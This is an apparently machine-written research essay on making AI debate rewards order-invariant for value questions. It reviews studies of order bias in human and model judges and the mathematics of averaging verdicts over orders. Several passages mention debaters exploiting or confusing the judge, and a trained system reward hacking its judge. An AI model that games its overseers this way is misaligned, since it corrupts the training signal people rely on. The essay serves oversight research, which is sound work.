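# Order-invariant training targets for AI debate on value questions

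## How debate training turns verdicts into a target, and where order enters

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions too hard for their human supervisors to answer alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue opposite sides of a question. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks a side. This verdict becomes the debaters' reward, so training makes speeches like the winning ones more likely and speeches like the losing ones less likely.

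Debate training is easiest to study on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. Value questions are about what is good, right or preferable, such as whether a city should ban private cars from its centre, and they have no agreed answers. On these questions, a trainer can reward only the judge's verdict. If that verdict changes when the judge sees the same arguments in a different order, it is unclear what the debaters are learning to do.

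### The game and its reward

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method as a game between two agents. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as to pick the agent who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is the other's loss, so each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning.

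In one example, two AI agents debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge did not need to know any of this beforehand, only to follow it once an agent brought it up. The hope is that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, agents that learn to win also learn to be truthful. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate, so the reward shapes the answers users get as well as the style of the speeches.

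The reward need not be all or nothing. Irving and colleagues suggest a score *a* between −1 and 1 for one agent and −*a* for the other, partly to discourage a losing agent from gambling on a confusing move. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, also use a graded reward. One agent, Alice, solves a mathematics problem, and the other, Bob, criticises her solution. An AI judge gives its verdict on the same exchange eight times, and each agent's reward is its share of the votes. If six of the eight go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. Taking eight votes smooths out the judge's inconsistency from one reading to the next, but Alice comes first in every reading. If the judge favours whoever comes first, all eight votes carry that bias.

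### Judging without an answer key

In mathematics, a bias like that shows up as error. Kenton and colleagues kept the reference answers out of debate training and used them only to monitor it. For comparison, they trained a system with no opponent, whose solutions the judge accepted or rejected. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which meant it had learned to exploit the judge. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed consistent with the reference answers for much longer, and peak accuracy was about two percentage points higher. They also list subjective value judgements among the tasks that most need this kind of oversight. On those tasks, a trainer could still plot the reward but would have no accuracy curve to compare it with.

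Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model debate mathematically and define its error as the distance between the winning answer and the truth. If the question is which restaurant to visit, that distance could be how dissatisfied the diner would be, which the diner can find out by eating there. Another of their example questions is which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. People who disagree about immigration often disagree about what counts as a benefit, so they share no measure of distance from the truth. When two verdicts on such a question conflict, nothing outside the judge shows which is mistaken, or whether either is.

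Carro and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran debates on subjective questions. They point out that neither the judge nor the debaters have access to the truth on these questions, so nobody can compute the judge's accuracy. They still argue for testing debate on such questions, because poor training signals there could amplify bias or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

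Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, had already called for experiments of this kind, with people in all three roles, since some problems may appear only when people discuss value-laden questions in ordinary language. They suggest that the correct answer could be defined as what the judge would say if they knew their own biases and had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell doubt that it is well defined for actual people, and even if it is, trainers can't observe it.

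They also describe an experiment that doesn't require knowing the right answer. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent around 5,000 résumés to real job advertisers and randomly varied whether the applicant's name sounded White or African American. The name changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants the employers ought to have called, but most people would agree that the name should not have decided it. Order can be used as a test in the same way. Even though no one can mark a verdict on the car ban right or wrong, anyone can check whether it stays the same when the order changes, since that gives neither side a new reason.

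This check is partial. A judge who always opposes the ban, whatever the debaters say, passes it perfectly.

Irving and colleagues suggested a related test in 2018. They write that debate is not working if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end, and that an experimenter can check for this by asking for the judge's opinion along the way. They too wanted experiments on moral questions with biased judges.

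The UK AI Security Institute has so far left value questions out of its main argument for debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by its researchers Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), outlines a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. The sketch covers only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excludes questions that involve "(some notion of) value judgements".

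Buhl and colleagues' treatment of the judge helps to explain the restriction. They argue that the judge's random errors should average out over training, and that systematic errors are the main concern. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the judge's systematic error, measured against reality, stays within some bound. Trial debates in mathematics could supply part of that evidence. In areas where nobody can verify the answers, researchers could look for known biases but might miss unknown ones. Buhl and colleagues expect moral and emotional bias to matter less in AI research than elsewhere. The restriction is a reasonable way to make the argument tractable, but it leaves value questions without a comparable argument. Speaking order can also cause systematic error. If the side in favour of the car ban always speaks first, an order effect biases every debate in the same direction,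 and running more debates would not remove it.

### Order, frame and three kinds of swap

Order here means the sequence in which the judge sees the sides or their arguments. Frame means the wording or setting around the same options and considerations. For example, "Should the city ban private cars from its centre?" and "Should the city go on admitting private cars to its centre?" frame the same two policies differently. Irving and Askell think that asking for a preference "in light of" a particular argument may draw out better answers. This changes more than the frame, because it can give the judge a consideration that the plain question left out.

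People use the word "swap" for at least three different operations, and each of them tests something different.

- A **label swap** exchanges the names of the answers, such as A and B, and leaves every speech where it was. It shows whether the judge has a liking for a letter.
- A **replay swap** shows a judge the same speeches with the two sides in the opposite order. The words stay fixed, so a changed verdict comes either from the order or from the judge's inconsistency between readings.
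- A **rerun swap** holds the debate again with the other side speaking first. The debaters write new speeches, and whoever now speaks second can answer what the first speaker has just said.

Label bias is easy to confuse with order bias. If the side that comes first is always labelled A, swapping the order in a replay also swaps the labels, so a judge who likes the letter A will look like one who favours whichever side comes first. Keeping each side's label fixed when the order changes removes the ambiguity.

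Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) use a replay swap in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Both debaters write their speeches for a round at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds, and the experimenters then exchange the positions of the two speeches. They obtain 200 debates from 100 pairs of opposing statements. The swap suits this format because neither speech in a round replies to the other. In a debate with alternating turns, a replay swap can put a rebuttal before the claim it rebuts.

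Irving and colleagues proposed something close to a rerun swap. They worried that speaking first might help or hurt an agent, and one remedy they suggested was to hold two debates on each question, with each agent going first once. The judge would then decide which agent had done better overall, which doubles the reading. This differs from collecting a separate verdict on each debate because the judge combines the two.

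The one experiment in the 2018 paper separates the two operations. Two agents each claim that a handwritten digit, hidden from the judge, is a particular number, and one of them is lying. They take turns revealing single pixels, six in all. The judge is an image classifier that receives the revealed pixels as one picture, with no record of their order, so a replay swap could not change its verdict. Speaking order still affected who won. The honest agent won 87.4% of games when it moved first and 90.4% when the liar did, because the agent who moves second can respond to the other's choices.

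A rerun swap is weaker evidence against a judge than a replay swap, because a verdict that changes after a rerun may be a sensible response to better speeches.

### What invariance asks of a training target

A training target is the rule that turns one or more verdicts into the reward or label used in training. Take a single debate and a replay swap. Let *x* be 1 if the side in favour wins when the judge reads it first, and 0 if it loses. Let *y* be the same when the judge reads it second. A training target is then a function *f*(*x*, *y*), with values between 0 and 1, that gives the reward for the side in favour. The other side receives 1 − *f*(*x*, *y*). A trainer who uses only one order has chosen *f* = *x* or *f* = *y*, perhaps without noticing. With more orders, or several readings in each, the function takes more inputs.

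An order-invariant target must give the same reward when the two verdicts are exchanged: *f*(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*y*, *x*). The target *f* = *x* fails because it gives a reward of 1 for a win in first position and a loss in second, but 0 for the reverse.

The second condition is that the rule treats both sides the same way. For the opponents, the verdict is 1 − *y* when the judge reads them first and 1 − *x* when the judge reads them second, so this condition requires *f*(1 − *y*, 1 − *x*) = 1 − *f*(*x*, *y*).

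Suppose each side wins when it comes first, so that *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. The opponents' pair of verdicts is also 1 and 0. The same rule applied to the same verdicts must pay both sides equally, and the two payments must add up to 1, so each side gets one half. The same is true if each side wins when it comes second. A trainer with one verdict per order who wants to reward every debate, treat both sides alike and keep the total fixed must therefore pay each side one half whenever the verdicts conflict. The alternatives are to leave those cases out of training or to gather more than the two verdicts, for instance by changing the format or asking the judge to think again.

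Invariance alone doesn't make a training target useful. A rule that gives every debater a reward of one half in every debate satisfies both conditions, but the debaters learn nothing from it. A useful target must at least also depend on the verdicts when they agree.

Whether invariance holds for each reward or only on average also matters. Kovařík and Carey choose at random who argues first and treat the debaters equally. Under best play, swapping the two answers then reverses the sign of the expected payoff without changing its size, so neither answer gains from its place in the order. But if a trainer tosses a coin once per debate and rewards the resulting verdict, the reward still depends on the toss. The order effect becomes noise that training can average out over many debates, though this requires more data.

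A claim of invariance also covers only the orders someone included. Two sides, each presented as a block, can be ordered in two ways. Six separate arguments can be ordered in 720 ways, and there is no complete list of possible frames.

Suppose one debater argues for banning private cars from the city centre, another argues against it, and a judge reads the same two speeches many times in each order. In this invented example, the side in favour wins 88% of verdicts when the judge reads it first and 27% when the judge reads it second. The opponents therefore win 73% of the time when they come first and 12% when they come second.

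On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, the case for the ban earns an average reward of 0.76 when it comes first and −0.46 when it comes second. The reward changes sign even though the speeches are identical. With eight votes per debate, the number Kenton and colleagues use, the ban would typically get about seven votes in the first order and two in the second. More readings in each order would measure this gap more precisely but would not remove it.

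The argument from fairness, which settled the matter for single verdicts, also fails to settle what reward the side in favour of the ban should get here, because the two sides no longer have the same record. The case for the ban does better when presented first than the case against it does when presented first, and the same holds when each is presented second. One could take that as modest support for the ban, or conclude that this judge mostly follows whichever case comes first and has no settled view to reward.

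## How far order moves verdicts: one study of people and one of language models

Two studies from 2026 measured how the order of arguments affects judges' verdicts. People who read debates about detective stories tended to side with whoever spoke first, while language models that gave moral advice leaned towards whichever reason came last. In both studies, the published percentages make it look easier than it is to tell how much of the result is due to order.

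### People judging detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues used four short detective stories with known culprits. For each story, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the original mystery had thought guilty. The debaters took turns and spoke three times each, first presenting facts that suited their side, then making their accusations, then replying to each other. The 369 judges were members of the public who had not read the stories. Each judged a single debate and earned a small bonus for naming the real culprit.

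The Brown University researchers mainly wanted to know whether rhetorical tricks could sway these judges. They made one plain version of each debate and 16 in which one side used a trick. That side might build its later speeches around the facts it had opened with (anchoring), pad them with extra detail, use technical jargon or rely on a logical fallacy. This gave 68 debates, four plain and 64 manipulated.

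The side that spoke first was always called Side A. Judges did much better when Side A was the one accusing the real culprit:

| Debates | Accuracy when the correct side spoke first | Accuracy when the correct side spoke second |
|---|---|---|
| All debates | 63% (179 judges) | 41% (190 judges) |
| Plain debates only | 75% (32 judges) | 32% (40 judges) |

The 95% confidence interval for the gap is 12 to 32 percentage points across all debates and 22 to 63 points in the plain ones. Value questions have no correct side, so the first speaker's win rate is a more useful figure for them. Based on the study's counts, the first speaker won 61% of all verdicts and 71% of verdicts on plain debates.

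This would be a large bias to build into a reward if speaking order caused it, but the study's design cannot establish that it did. The culprit's accuser spoke first in every debate about two of the stories, and the innocent suspect's accuser spoke first in every debate about the other two. Comparing debates where the correct side went first with debates where it went second therefore also compares two different pairs of stories. If the first pair was easier to solve, the same gap would appear without any order effect.

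No story appears in both speaking orders, so the data cannot separate the effect of order from the effect of story, though Liu and colleagues write that balancing the order allowed them to estimate its effect without confounding. The balance does stop an advantage for first speakers from raising or lowering accuracy across the study as a whole.

The stories seem to have differed in difficulty. Among the roughly two thirds of judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% for the missing quarterback, 66% for the necklace, 51% for a story about a leprechaun's trophy and 29% for one about a missing briefcase. Judging by the questionnaire and one judge's comments, the debater accusing the culprit spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories. The higher accuracy in those two stories could reflect either order or difficulty. However, the trophy and briefcase debates had the same order,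 and their accuracy still differed by 22 points, which is as large as the whole gap the study attributes to order.

The judges' explanations suggest one source of these differences. In the necklace story, a telling clue was the marks that pointed heels had left in a carpet. Of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence in that story, 29 named the culprit, compared with four of the other 16. In the trophy and briefcase stories, only three explanations relied mainly on physical evidence.

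The small number of stories also limits what the statistics can show. The study reports a very small p-value for the order effect, but the calculation treats the 369 judges as independent pieces of evidence about order, even though they judged only four stories between them. There are six ways to choose which two of the four stories open with the culprit's accuser, so if order made no difference and someone chose at random, there would be a one in six chance of choosing the two easiest stories.

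Rerunning each debate with the other side opening would settle the question. It would also show whether speaking first helps in this format, unlike in Irving and colleagues' pixel game, where moving second was an advantage.

The evidence for the effect of the rhetorical tricks is stronger. Both sides used every trick in every story while the speaking order stayed fixed, so differences between stories cancel out. Side A was chosen by 67% of judges when it used a trick and by almost exactly half when Side B used one, a difference of about 17 percentage points. Half of this difference, 8.6 points, is the study's estimate of the average shift towards the side using the trick, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

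This figure covers only manipulated debates that moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it, because the researchers discarded the rest. They also had too few judges to establish an effect for any single trick. Still, the result matters for the design of training targets. A debater can use the same jargon and padding whether it speaks first or second, so removing order effects would not remove the effect of these tricks.

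### Language models weighing moral dilemmas

The detective stories have solutions, which value questions lack. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) used 200 moral dilemmas, which are closer to value questions. Half were everyday problems, such as whether to buy cheap supplies made in sweatshops for a charity event. The other half were problems an AI agent might face. Each dilemma came with one reason for an action and one against it, and reasonable people could disagree about what to do.

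The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested four language models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. A simulated user described the situation, gave both reasons, then asked what to do. There were no debaters, but the model's task resembled a judge's, since it had to weigh a case for each side and reach a decision.

The researchers varied the order of the two reasons and whether the user gave both in one message or in two, with a reply from the model in between. Some users stated their own view, and some added a relevant or irrelevant remark. These variations gave 60 conversations per dilemma for each model, or 48,000 in total. A separate AI grader scored each final answer from −1 (definitely do not do it) to 1 (definitely do it). On a sample of answers, the grader gave exactly the same score as human raters 86% of the time, while two human raters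 agreed with each other 94% of the time.

Changing the order of the reasons reversed the recommendation for or against the action in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 22.3%. All four models gave more weight to the last reason, which psychologists call a recency effect.

The size of this effect depended on how the reasons were presented. The table below shows the odds of a more favourable answer when the reason for the action came last, divided by the odds when it came first. A value of 1 means order made no difference on average. The values are converted from the log-odds in Tennant and colleagues' statistical analysis.

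| Model | Reasons in two messages | Reasons in one message |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.66 | 1.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.55 | 1.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.48 | 1.04 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.64 | 1.04 |

The order effect was statistically significant for every model when the reasons came in two messages, and for none when they came in one. The models differed little from each other, and the effect depended much more on whether a model had to respond to one reason before receiving the other.

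The two-message result is harder to interpret than the one-message result. With one message, the experiment is close to a replay swap, because the model reads the same two reasons in the opposite order before it says anything. With two messages, the model replies to the first reason before it reads the second, and that reply stays in the conversation. Changing the order changes that reply, so the model has read different text by the time it gives its final answer. In that respect, the comparison is more like a rerun swap.

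Giving a verdict only after reading a finished debate is more like the one-message version, while giving an opinion after each speech is more like the two-message version. Irving and colleagues suggested asking judges for these running opinions to see whether a debate is working. Given the DeepMind results, asking for them might make the final verdict depend more on order, although nobody has tested this with full debates.

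### Why a flip rate needs a repeat flip rate

The 13% to 22% figure is a flip rate, the share of verdicts that change when the order changes. The flip rate alone doesn't show how many of those changes were caused by order. A judge who tossed a coin for every verdict would have a flip rate of 50% and no order effect. Interpreting a flip rate also requires the repeat flip rate, which is how often the verdict changes when the judge sees the same material again in the same order.

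Suppose that a judge recommends an action with probability *p* when the case for it comes last and *q* when that case comes first, and that the readings are independent.

- The flip rate is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*).
- The repeat flip rate, averaged over the two orders, is *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*).
- The flip rate minus the repeat flip rate is (*p* − *q*)².

The difference between the flip rate and the repeat flip rate is the square of the order effect. Averaged over many questions, it is zero only if order affects none of them. In the invented debate about the car ban, the side in favour won 88% of verdicts in one order and 27% in the other, so the order effect is 0.61. The flip rate would be about 67% and the repeat flip rate about 30%. The difference is 37 percentage points, or 0.37, which is the square of 0.61.

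Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate of 22.3% is compatible with very different order effects. If its verdicts never changed on repetition, the typical effect of order on the probability of a recommendation would be 47 percentage points (as a root mean square across dilemmas). If 20% of them changed on repetition, the typical effect would be 15 points.

Tennant and colleagues do not report a repeat flip rate. They ran each conversation once, with a single random seed per model, because more seeds would have cost too much. They set the models' temperature to 0 to limit randomness, which makes a model choose its most probable next word at each step. They acknowledge that even then, commercial models can still give different answers to the same input.

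A perfectly repeatable model would have a repeat flip rate of zero, but its verdict on a finely balanced dilemma might still change after any small alteration to the text. A fairer comparison for such a model is a harmless change that leaves the order alone. The DeepMind experiment includes one, because in some conversations the user makes small talk, for instance about the weather, before asking for final advice. This changed the average answer by less than 0.03 on the scale from −1 to 1 for every model, but individual verdicts may have flipped in both directions and cancelled out. Counting those flips would show how much of the 13% to 22% might come from sensitivity to small changes in general, and the study's existing conversations should be enough to do it.

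The direction of the flips also helps separate an order effect from noise. Random flips should go towards the earlier reason as often as the later one. In the notation above, flips towards the later reason occur at a rate of *p*(1 − *q*) and flips towards the earlier reason at a rate of *q*(1 − *p*). The difference is *p* − *q*, so the noise cancels out. The consistent lean towards the later reason is therefore good evidence of an order effect when the reasons came in two messages. When they came in one message, there is almost no lean on average. The remaining flips could be noise or order effects that favour the first reason in some dilemmas and the last in others. A repeat flip rate would help distinguish these explanations.

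This distinction also affects what we can infer about a judge from a flip. Tennant and colleagues compare a model whose verdict depends on order to one that gives different answers to 3 + 1 and 1 + 3, and they consider the reasoning flawed in both cases. The comparison is weaker for a dilemma on which reasonable people disagree. At least one of two different answers to a sum must be wrong, but an adviser who is torn over a dilemma might recommend either action on a given day without making a mistake. Consistently favouring the last reason is harder to defend, because a reason's position has no bearing on how good it is.

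### People who answer the same question twice

Human judges also have a repeat flip rate, and it can be large. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which a character could cause one person's death to save five others. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should do it. Six to eight days later, they rated the same dilemmas again, in the same order. Only the characters' names had changed, to make participants less likely to remember the first round.

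On average, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale, from "should" to "should not" or the other way. The figure ranged from 8% to 20% across dilemmas. The average reversal covered 3.6 points on the scale, so most were not small adjustments. Just over half of the participants reversed their judgment on at least one of the six dilemmas. A further 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint. Some of these might also have become reversals if participants had to pick a side, as a debate judge does.

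Participants had a week to think the dilemmas over, and changing one's mind is no fault if there is a reason for it. To test whether reflection explained the reversals, the researchers invited everyone back for a third round, and 241 people remained in the analysis. Between the second and third rounds, 12% of ratings crossed the midpoint. A change made for a reason should usually last, but people who had reversed a judgment once were more likely to do so again. Participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals. Scores on tests of open-minded and reflective thinking also explained little. Some of the instability may come from the survey, if people take invented dilemmas less seriously than real ones.

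People can therefore have a flip rate of 14% when only the date and the characters' names change, which is within the range the DeepMind study reports for changes of order. This doesn't show that the models' flips are mostly noise, because the dilemmas differ and a week passed between the human answers. The repeat flip rate has to come from the same judges and questions as the flip rate, with the same interval between readings.

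It is hard to test whether a person would change their verdict if they read the same debate in a different order. People who judge a debate twice in one afternoon may remember their first verdict and stick to it, which makes them look more stable than they are. If they wait a week, their views may drift for other reasons. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by having each person judge only one debate. Any two verdicts in their study therefore come from different people, who might have disagreed even if they had read the same debate in the same order. Their design can reveal an average effect of order, provided that each story appears in both orders, but not how often an individual judge would change sides.

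### Where order made little difference

Besides the one-message conversations, a quite different task gave a reassuring result. *Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used debate to label whether a passage supports the answer to a search query. Two copies of the same language model start from opposite positions, one holding that the passage is relevant and the other that it is not. They criticise each other's arguments for up to two rounds and may change their minds. Their answer becomes the label if they agree, and a person decides if they still disagree, which happened in 3.5% of cases. The agreed labels had a balanced accuracy of 95.2% against expert judgments. Ban and colleagues swapped the copies' starting positions and report that order made no difference.

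This is weak evidence about a debate judge. No separate judge reads the two sides' arguments, and the swap changes which copy defends which position. Because both copies are the same model, the swap may do little more than exchange their names. The debaters can also concede to each other, and the hardest cases go to people.

The task also differs: whether a passage supports an answer is a factual question, and in most cases the evidence probably points clearly one way. An order effect of a given strength changes fewer verdicts when one side is already well ahead. Suppose coming last adds 0.5 to the log-odds of winning, which is about the size of the effect in the DeepMind study's two-message conversations. This would raise a side's share of verdicts from 50% to 62%, but only from 95% to 97% if it was already far ahead.

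Order effects can therefore be small on factual labels and large on value questions, even if the judge is equally biased in both. Tennant and colleagues deliberately chose dilemmas without an obvious answer, and the Brown researchers chose innocent suspects whom many readers had found convincing. Changing the order can affect verdicts most in close cases like these.

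## Averaging verdicts over orders: the 2024 debate experiments

The order-averaged target is a simple way to stop order from deciding a debater's reward. It is the mean of the verdicts collected in every order. With one verdict from each of two orders, *x* and *y*, the target is *f*(*x*, *y*) = (*x* + *y*)/2. A side earns 1 if it wins in both orders, 0 if it loses in both, and one half if the verdicts conflict.

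Many researchers who use language models as judges already average verdicts over orders under another name. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of that work, describes a "swapping operation" in which the model compares two answers twice, once in each order, and the researchers record a tie if the results conflict. If a tie counts as half a win, the result equals the average over the two orders. Discarding the ties gives a different target, which rewards only verdicts that are the same in both orders.

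Two 2024 studies tested judging debates in both orders. One recommends doing this for every debate, while the other found that a single reading in a random order is enough. Their conclusions differ mostly because they compared the two readings with different baselines.

### What the two studies swapped

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models debated questions about science-fiction stories. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one. Both could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and their quotations from the story, and a program had checked the quotations against the text. Each debate had three rounds, and in each round the two debaters wrote their speeches simultaneously.

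Language-model judges read each transcript twice, with the debaters' positions and labels both exchanged for the second reading, which combined a replay swap with a label swap. One model the researchers tried, GPT-4-Base, always picked A, which could reflect a bias toward the letter or toward the first position.

Among the main judges, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy depended most on the order. People who read the debates showed little position bias. Khan and colleagues used both methods in the same study. Models judged each debate twice, once in each order, while each person saw a transcript in a single order chosen at random.

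They also checked how confident GPT-4-Turbo was when its verdict flipped. They had expected its confidence to be close to 50%, as if it were guessing. Its average confidence did fall, but they report that in 25% of cases it remained more than 98% confident even when it reversed its decision. A judge's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether its verdict would change if the order were swapped.

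Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the method to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. They used four language models as judges. When they ran a debate in one order, they chose at random whether the correct answer came first. When they used both orders, they generated a new debate for the reverse order. This is a rerun swap, but the debaters wrote simultaneously, so coming second gave neither debater a chance to reply.

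Using both orders did not significantly change the judges' average accuracy. The judges often favoured one position, more so in debates than in the other formats. But the average position of their chosen answer was the same with both orders as with one random order, and using both reduced only the variance. Kenton and colleagues concluded that randomising the order is sufficient, and it needs half as many readings as using both orders.

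A footnote in their study helps to explain the disagreement. Khan and colleagues had told them privately that their own single-order runs always put the correct answer first. With that order, a judge that favours the first answer looks more accurate than it is, and a second reading in the opposite order corrects the error. The later study already randomized the order in its single-order runs, so it had no such error to correct.

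The unchanged average position is weak evidence of how strongly order affected the judges. A judge who ignores the arguments and always chooses the first answer has an average position of 1 and an accuracy of about 50%, whether it reads each debate in both orders or in one random order. Apart from chance variation, the two procedures would give the same average position and accuracy for any judge, however biased. Because Kenton and colleagues wrote new speeches for the reverse order, no judge read the same transcript both ways, so their data don't give a flip rate.

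Balancing the speaking order gives each debater an equal share of the advantage of speaking second, but later debates on subjective questions show that the judge still favours the second speaker in individual debates. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, the debaters took turns, and each of them argued both positions and opened the debate at least once. The second speaker still won more than half of the 290 debates for every pairing of models.

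### Why one random order is enough on average

Let *S* be the speeches in a debate about the car ban. Let *p*₁(*S*) be the probability that the side in favour wins when the judge reads it first, and *p*₂(*S*) the probability that it wins when the judge reads it second. The order-averaged target for these speeches is

*R*(*S*) = ½*p*₁(*S*) + ½*p*₂(*S*).

Suppose the trainer tosses a fair coin to choose the order and collects one verdict, *V*, which is 1 if the side in favour wins and 0 otherwise. The probability of a win is *p*₁(*S*) half the time and *p*₂(*S*) the other half, so the expected value of *V* is *R*(*S*). *V* is therefore an unbiased estimate of the order-averaged target.

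A common way to train a debater is to adjust its parameters in the direction *V* × ∇log π(*S*), where π(*S*) is the probability that the debater produces those speeches and ∇ is the gradient with respect to its parameters. This makes winning speeches more likely. For given speeches, the expected value of *V* is *R*(*S*), so the expected update is *R*(*S*) × ∇log π(*S*), which is the update that the order-averaged target would produce. The two methods therefore give the same average update over the speeches the debater might write, although the coin toss adds noise to each step.

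The first of the argument's two conditions is that the order must be independent of the speeches, so the debaters should either finish before the coin toss or not know its result. A debater who knows it will come first can learn to write speeches that work in that position.

The other condition is that the update must be proportional to the reward. Some training algorithms rescale rewards according to how widely they vary within a batch, which makes the equivalence only approximate. Majority voting can also break it. Khan and colleagues found that a majority of three GPT-4-Turbo verdicts was about four percentage points more accurate than a single verdict. That is a clear benefit on a question with a correct answer. But in the car-ban example, the side in favour wins 57.5% of verdicts when the order is random. It would win about 61% of three-vote majorities, and this share would approach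 100% as the number of votes grew. With enough votes, a narrow lead would become a near-certain win, which is hard to justify on a question that divides judges.

Randomisation is also easy to use with more than two options. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) had AI judges rank the answers of five models, and randomised the order separately for each call to a judge. Five answers can appear in 120 orders, so repeating 15,000 rankings in every order would take 1.8 million calls. These judges showed little position bias. Depending on its position, an answer came top 17.9% to 22.4% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if position made no difference.

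Neither of the 2024 debate studies trained its debaters on the verdicts, so the claim about training rests on the mathematics. The studies did not test how much the extra noise would slow learning.

### What a mean verdict measures

An unbiased estimate is useful only if it estimates something worth knowing. A simple model of how position affects a judge helps show what the order average measures.

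The model uses log-odds, which for a side that wins with probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). They are zero for an even chance, positive for a likely win and negative for a likely loss. Suppose the judge's log-odds of favouring the ban are *m* + *b* when the case for it comes first and *m* − *b* when it comes second. Here *m* is the merit the judge sees in the case for the ban relative to the case against it, and *b* is a bonus for coming first. Liu and colleagues use the same kind of model to estimate the effect of rhetorical tricks in their detective debates.

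With a merit of 0.5 and a position bonus of 1.5, the log-odds are 2.0 in one order and −1.0 in the other, which give the win rates of 0.881 and 0.269 used in the invented car-ban example. Their mean is 0.575, whereas a judge who saw the same merit and had no position bonus would favour the ban with a probability of 0.622. Averaging the verdicts removes the dependence on order but does not recover the unbiased judge's win rate.

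Adding the bonus raises the win rate from 0.622 by 26 percentage points, while subtracting it lowers the rate by 35, because an order effect shifts fewer verdicts when one side is already well ahead. The two changes cancel in log-odds but not in win rates, since the average of 2.0 and −1.0 is 0.5, which converts back to 0.622.

The table shows how this depends on the size of the bonus when the merit stays at 0.5. Its last three columns give the variance of the estimated reward, a measure of noise.

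| Position bonus | Win rate when first | Win rate when second | Mean | Variance, one random order | Variance, two random orders | Variance, one verdict in each order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.235 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| 0.45 | 0.721 | 0.512 | 0.617 | 0.236 | 0.118 | 0.113 |
| 1.5 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.575 | 0.244 | 0.122 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.989 | 0.029 | 0.509 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.010 |

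The mean stays above one half in every row, as it always does in this model for the side with greater merit. But as the bonus grows, the mean approaches one half and a debater gains less by making a better case. A bonus of 4 is plausible for a language model, since GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident in opposite verdicts for the two orders, which in this model requires a bonus of at least 3.9.

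This also gives the weaker side a reason to make the judge more sensitive to order, even though the order-averaged target is itself invariant to order. The opponents of the ban would receive an average reward of 0.378 from a judge with no position bonus, 0.425 if the bonus were 1.5 and 0.491 if it were 4. If their speeches could make the debate harder to follow, so that the judge relied more on whichever case came first, their average reward would rise without better arguments.

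Averaging log-odds would avoid these problems if the model were right. The formula needs only the two win rates:

√(*p*₁*p*₂) / [√(*p*₁*p*₂) + √((1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂))].

Those win rates are hard to find. A single verdict is a win or a loss, so its log-odds would be infinite, either positive or negative. A trainer could estimate the win rates from many readings of the same speeches, but no reward calculated from a fixed number of verdicts has exactly this expected value for every judge. One random order is therefore no longer sufficient.

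A language model can supply a probability directly, through the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" in its answer. But Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's probabilities were overconfident, and averaging log-odds gives extreme probabilities a lot of weight. Suppose a model gives the ban a probability of 99.9% in one order and 27% in the other. The average of the log-odds implies a probability of 95%, so the overconfident reading largely determines the result.

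Both methods also fail if an argument works only when the judge reads it first. Imagine the opponents cite traffic figures from a street that had roadworks at the time, and the supporters' speech warns about this. The warning makes a judge who reads it first discount the figures, but has no effect on one who has already formed an impression from them. Say it adds 1.0 to the supporters' log-odds in the first case and nothing in the second.

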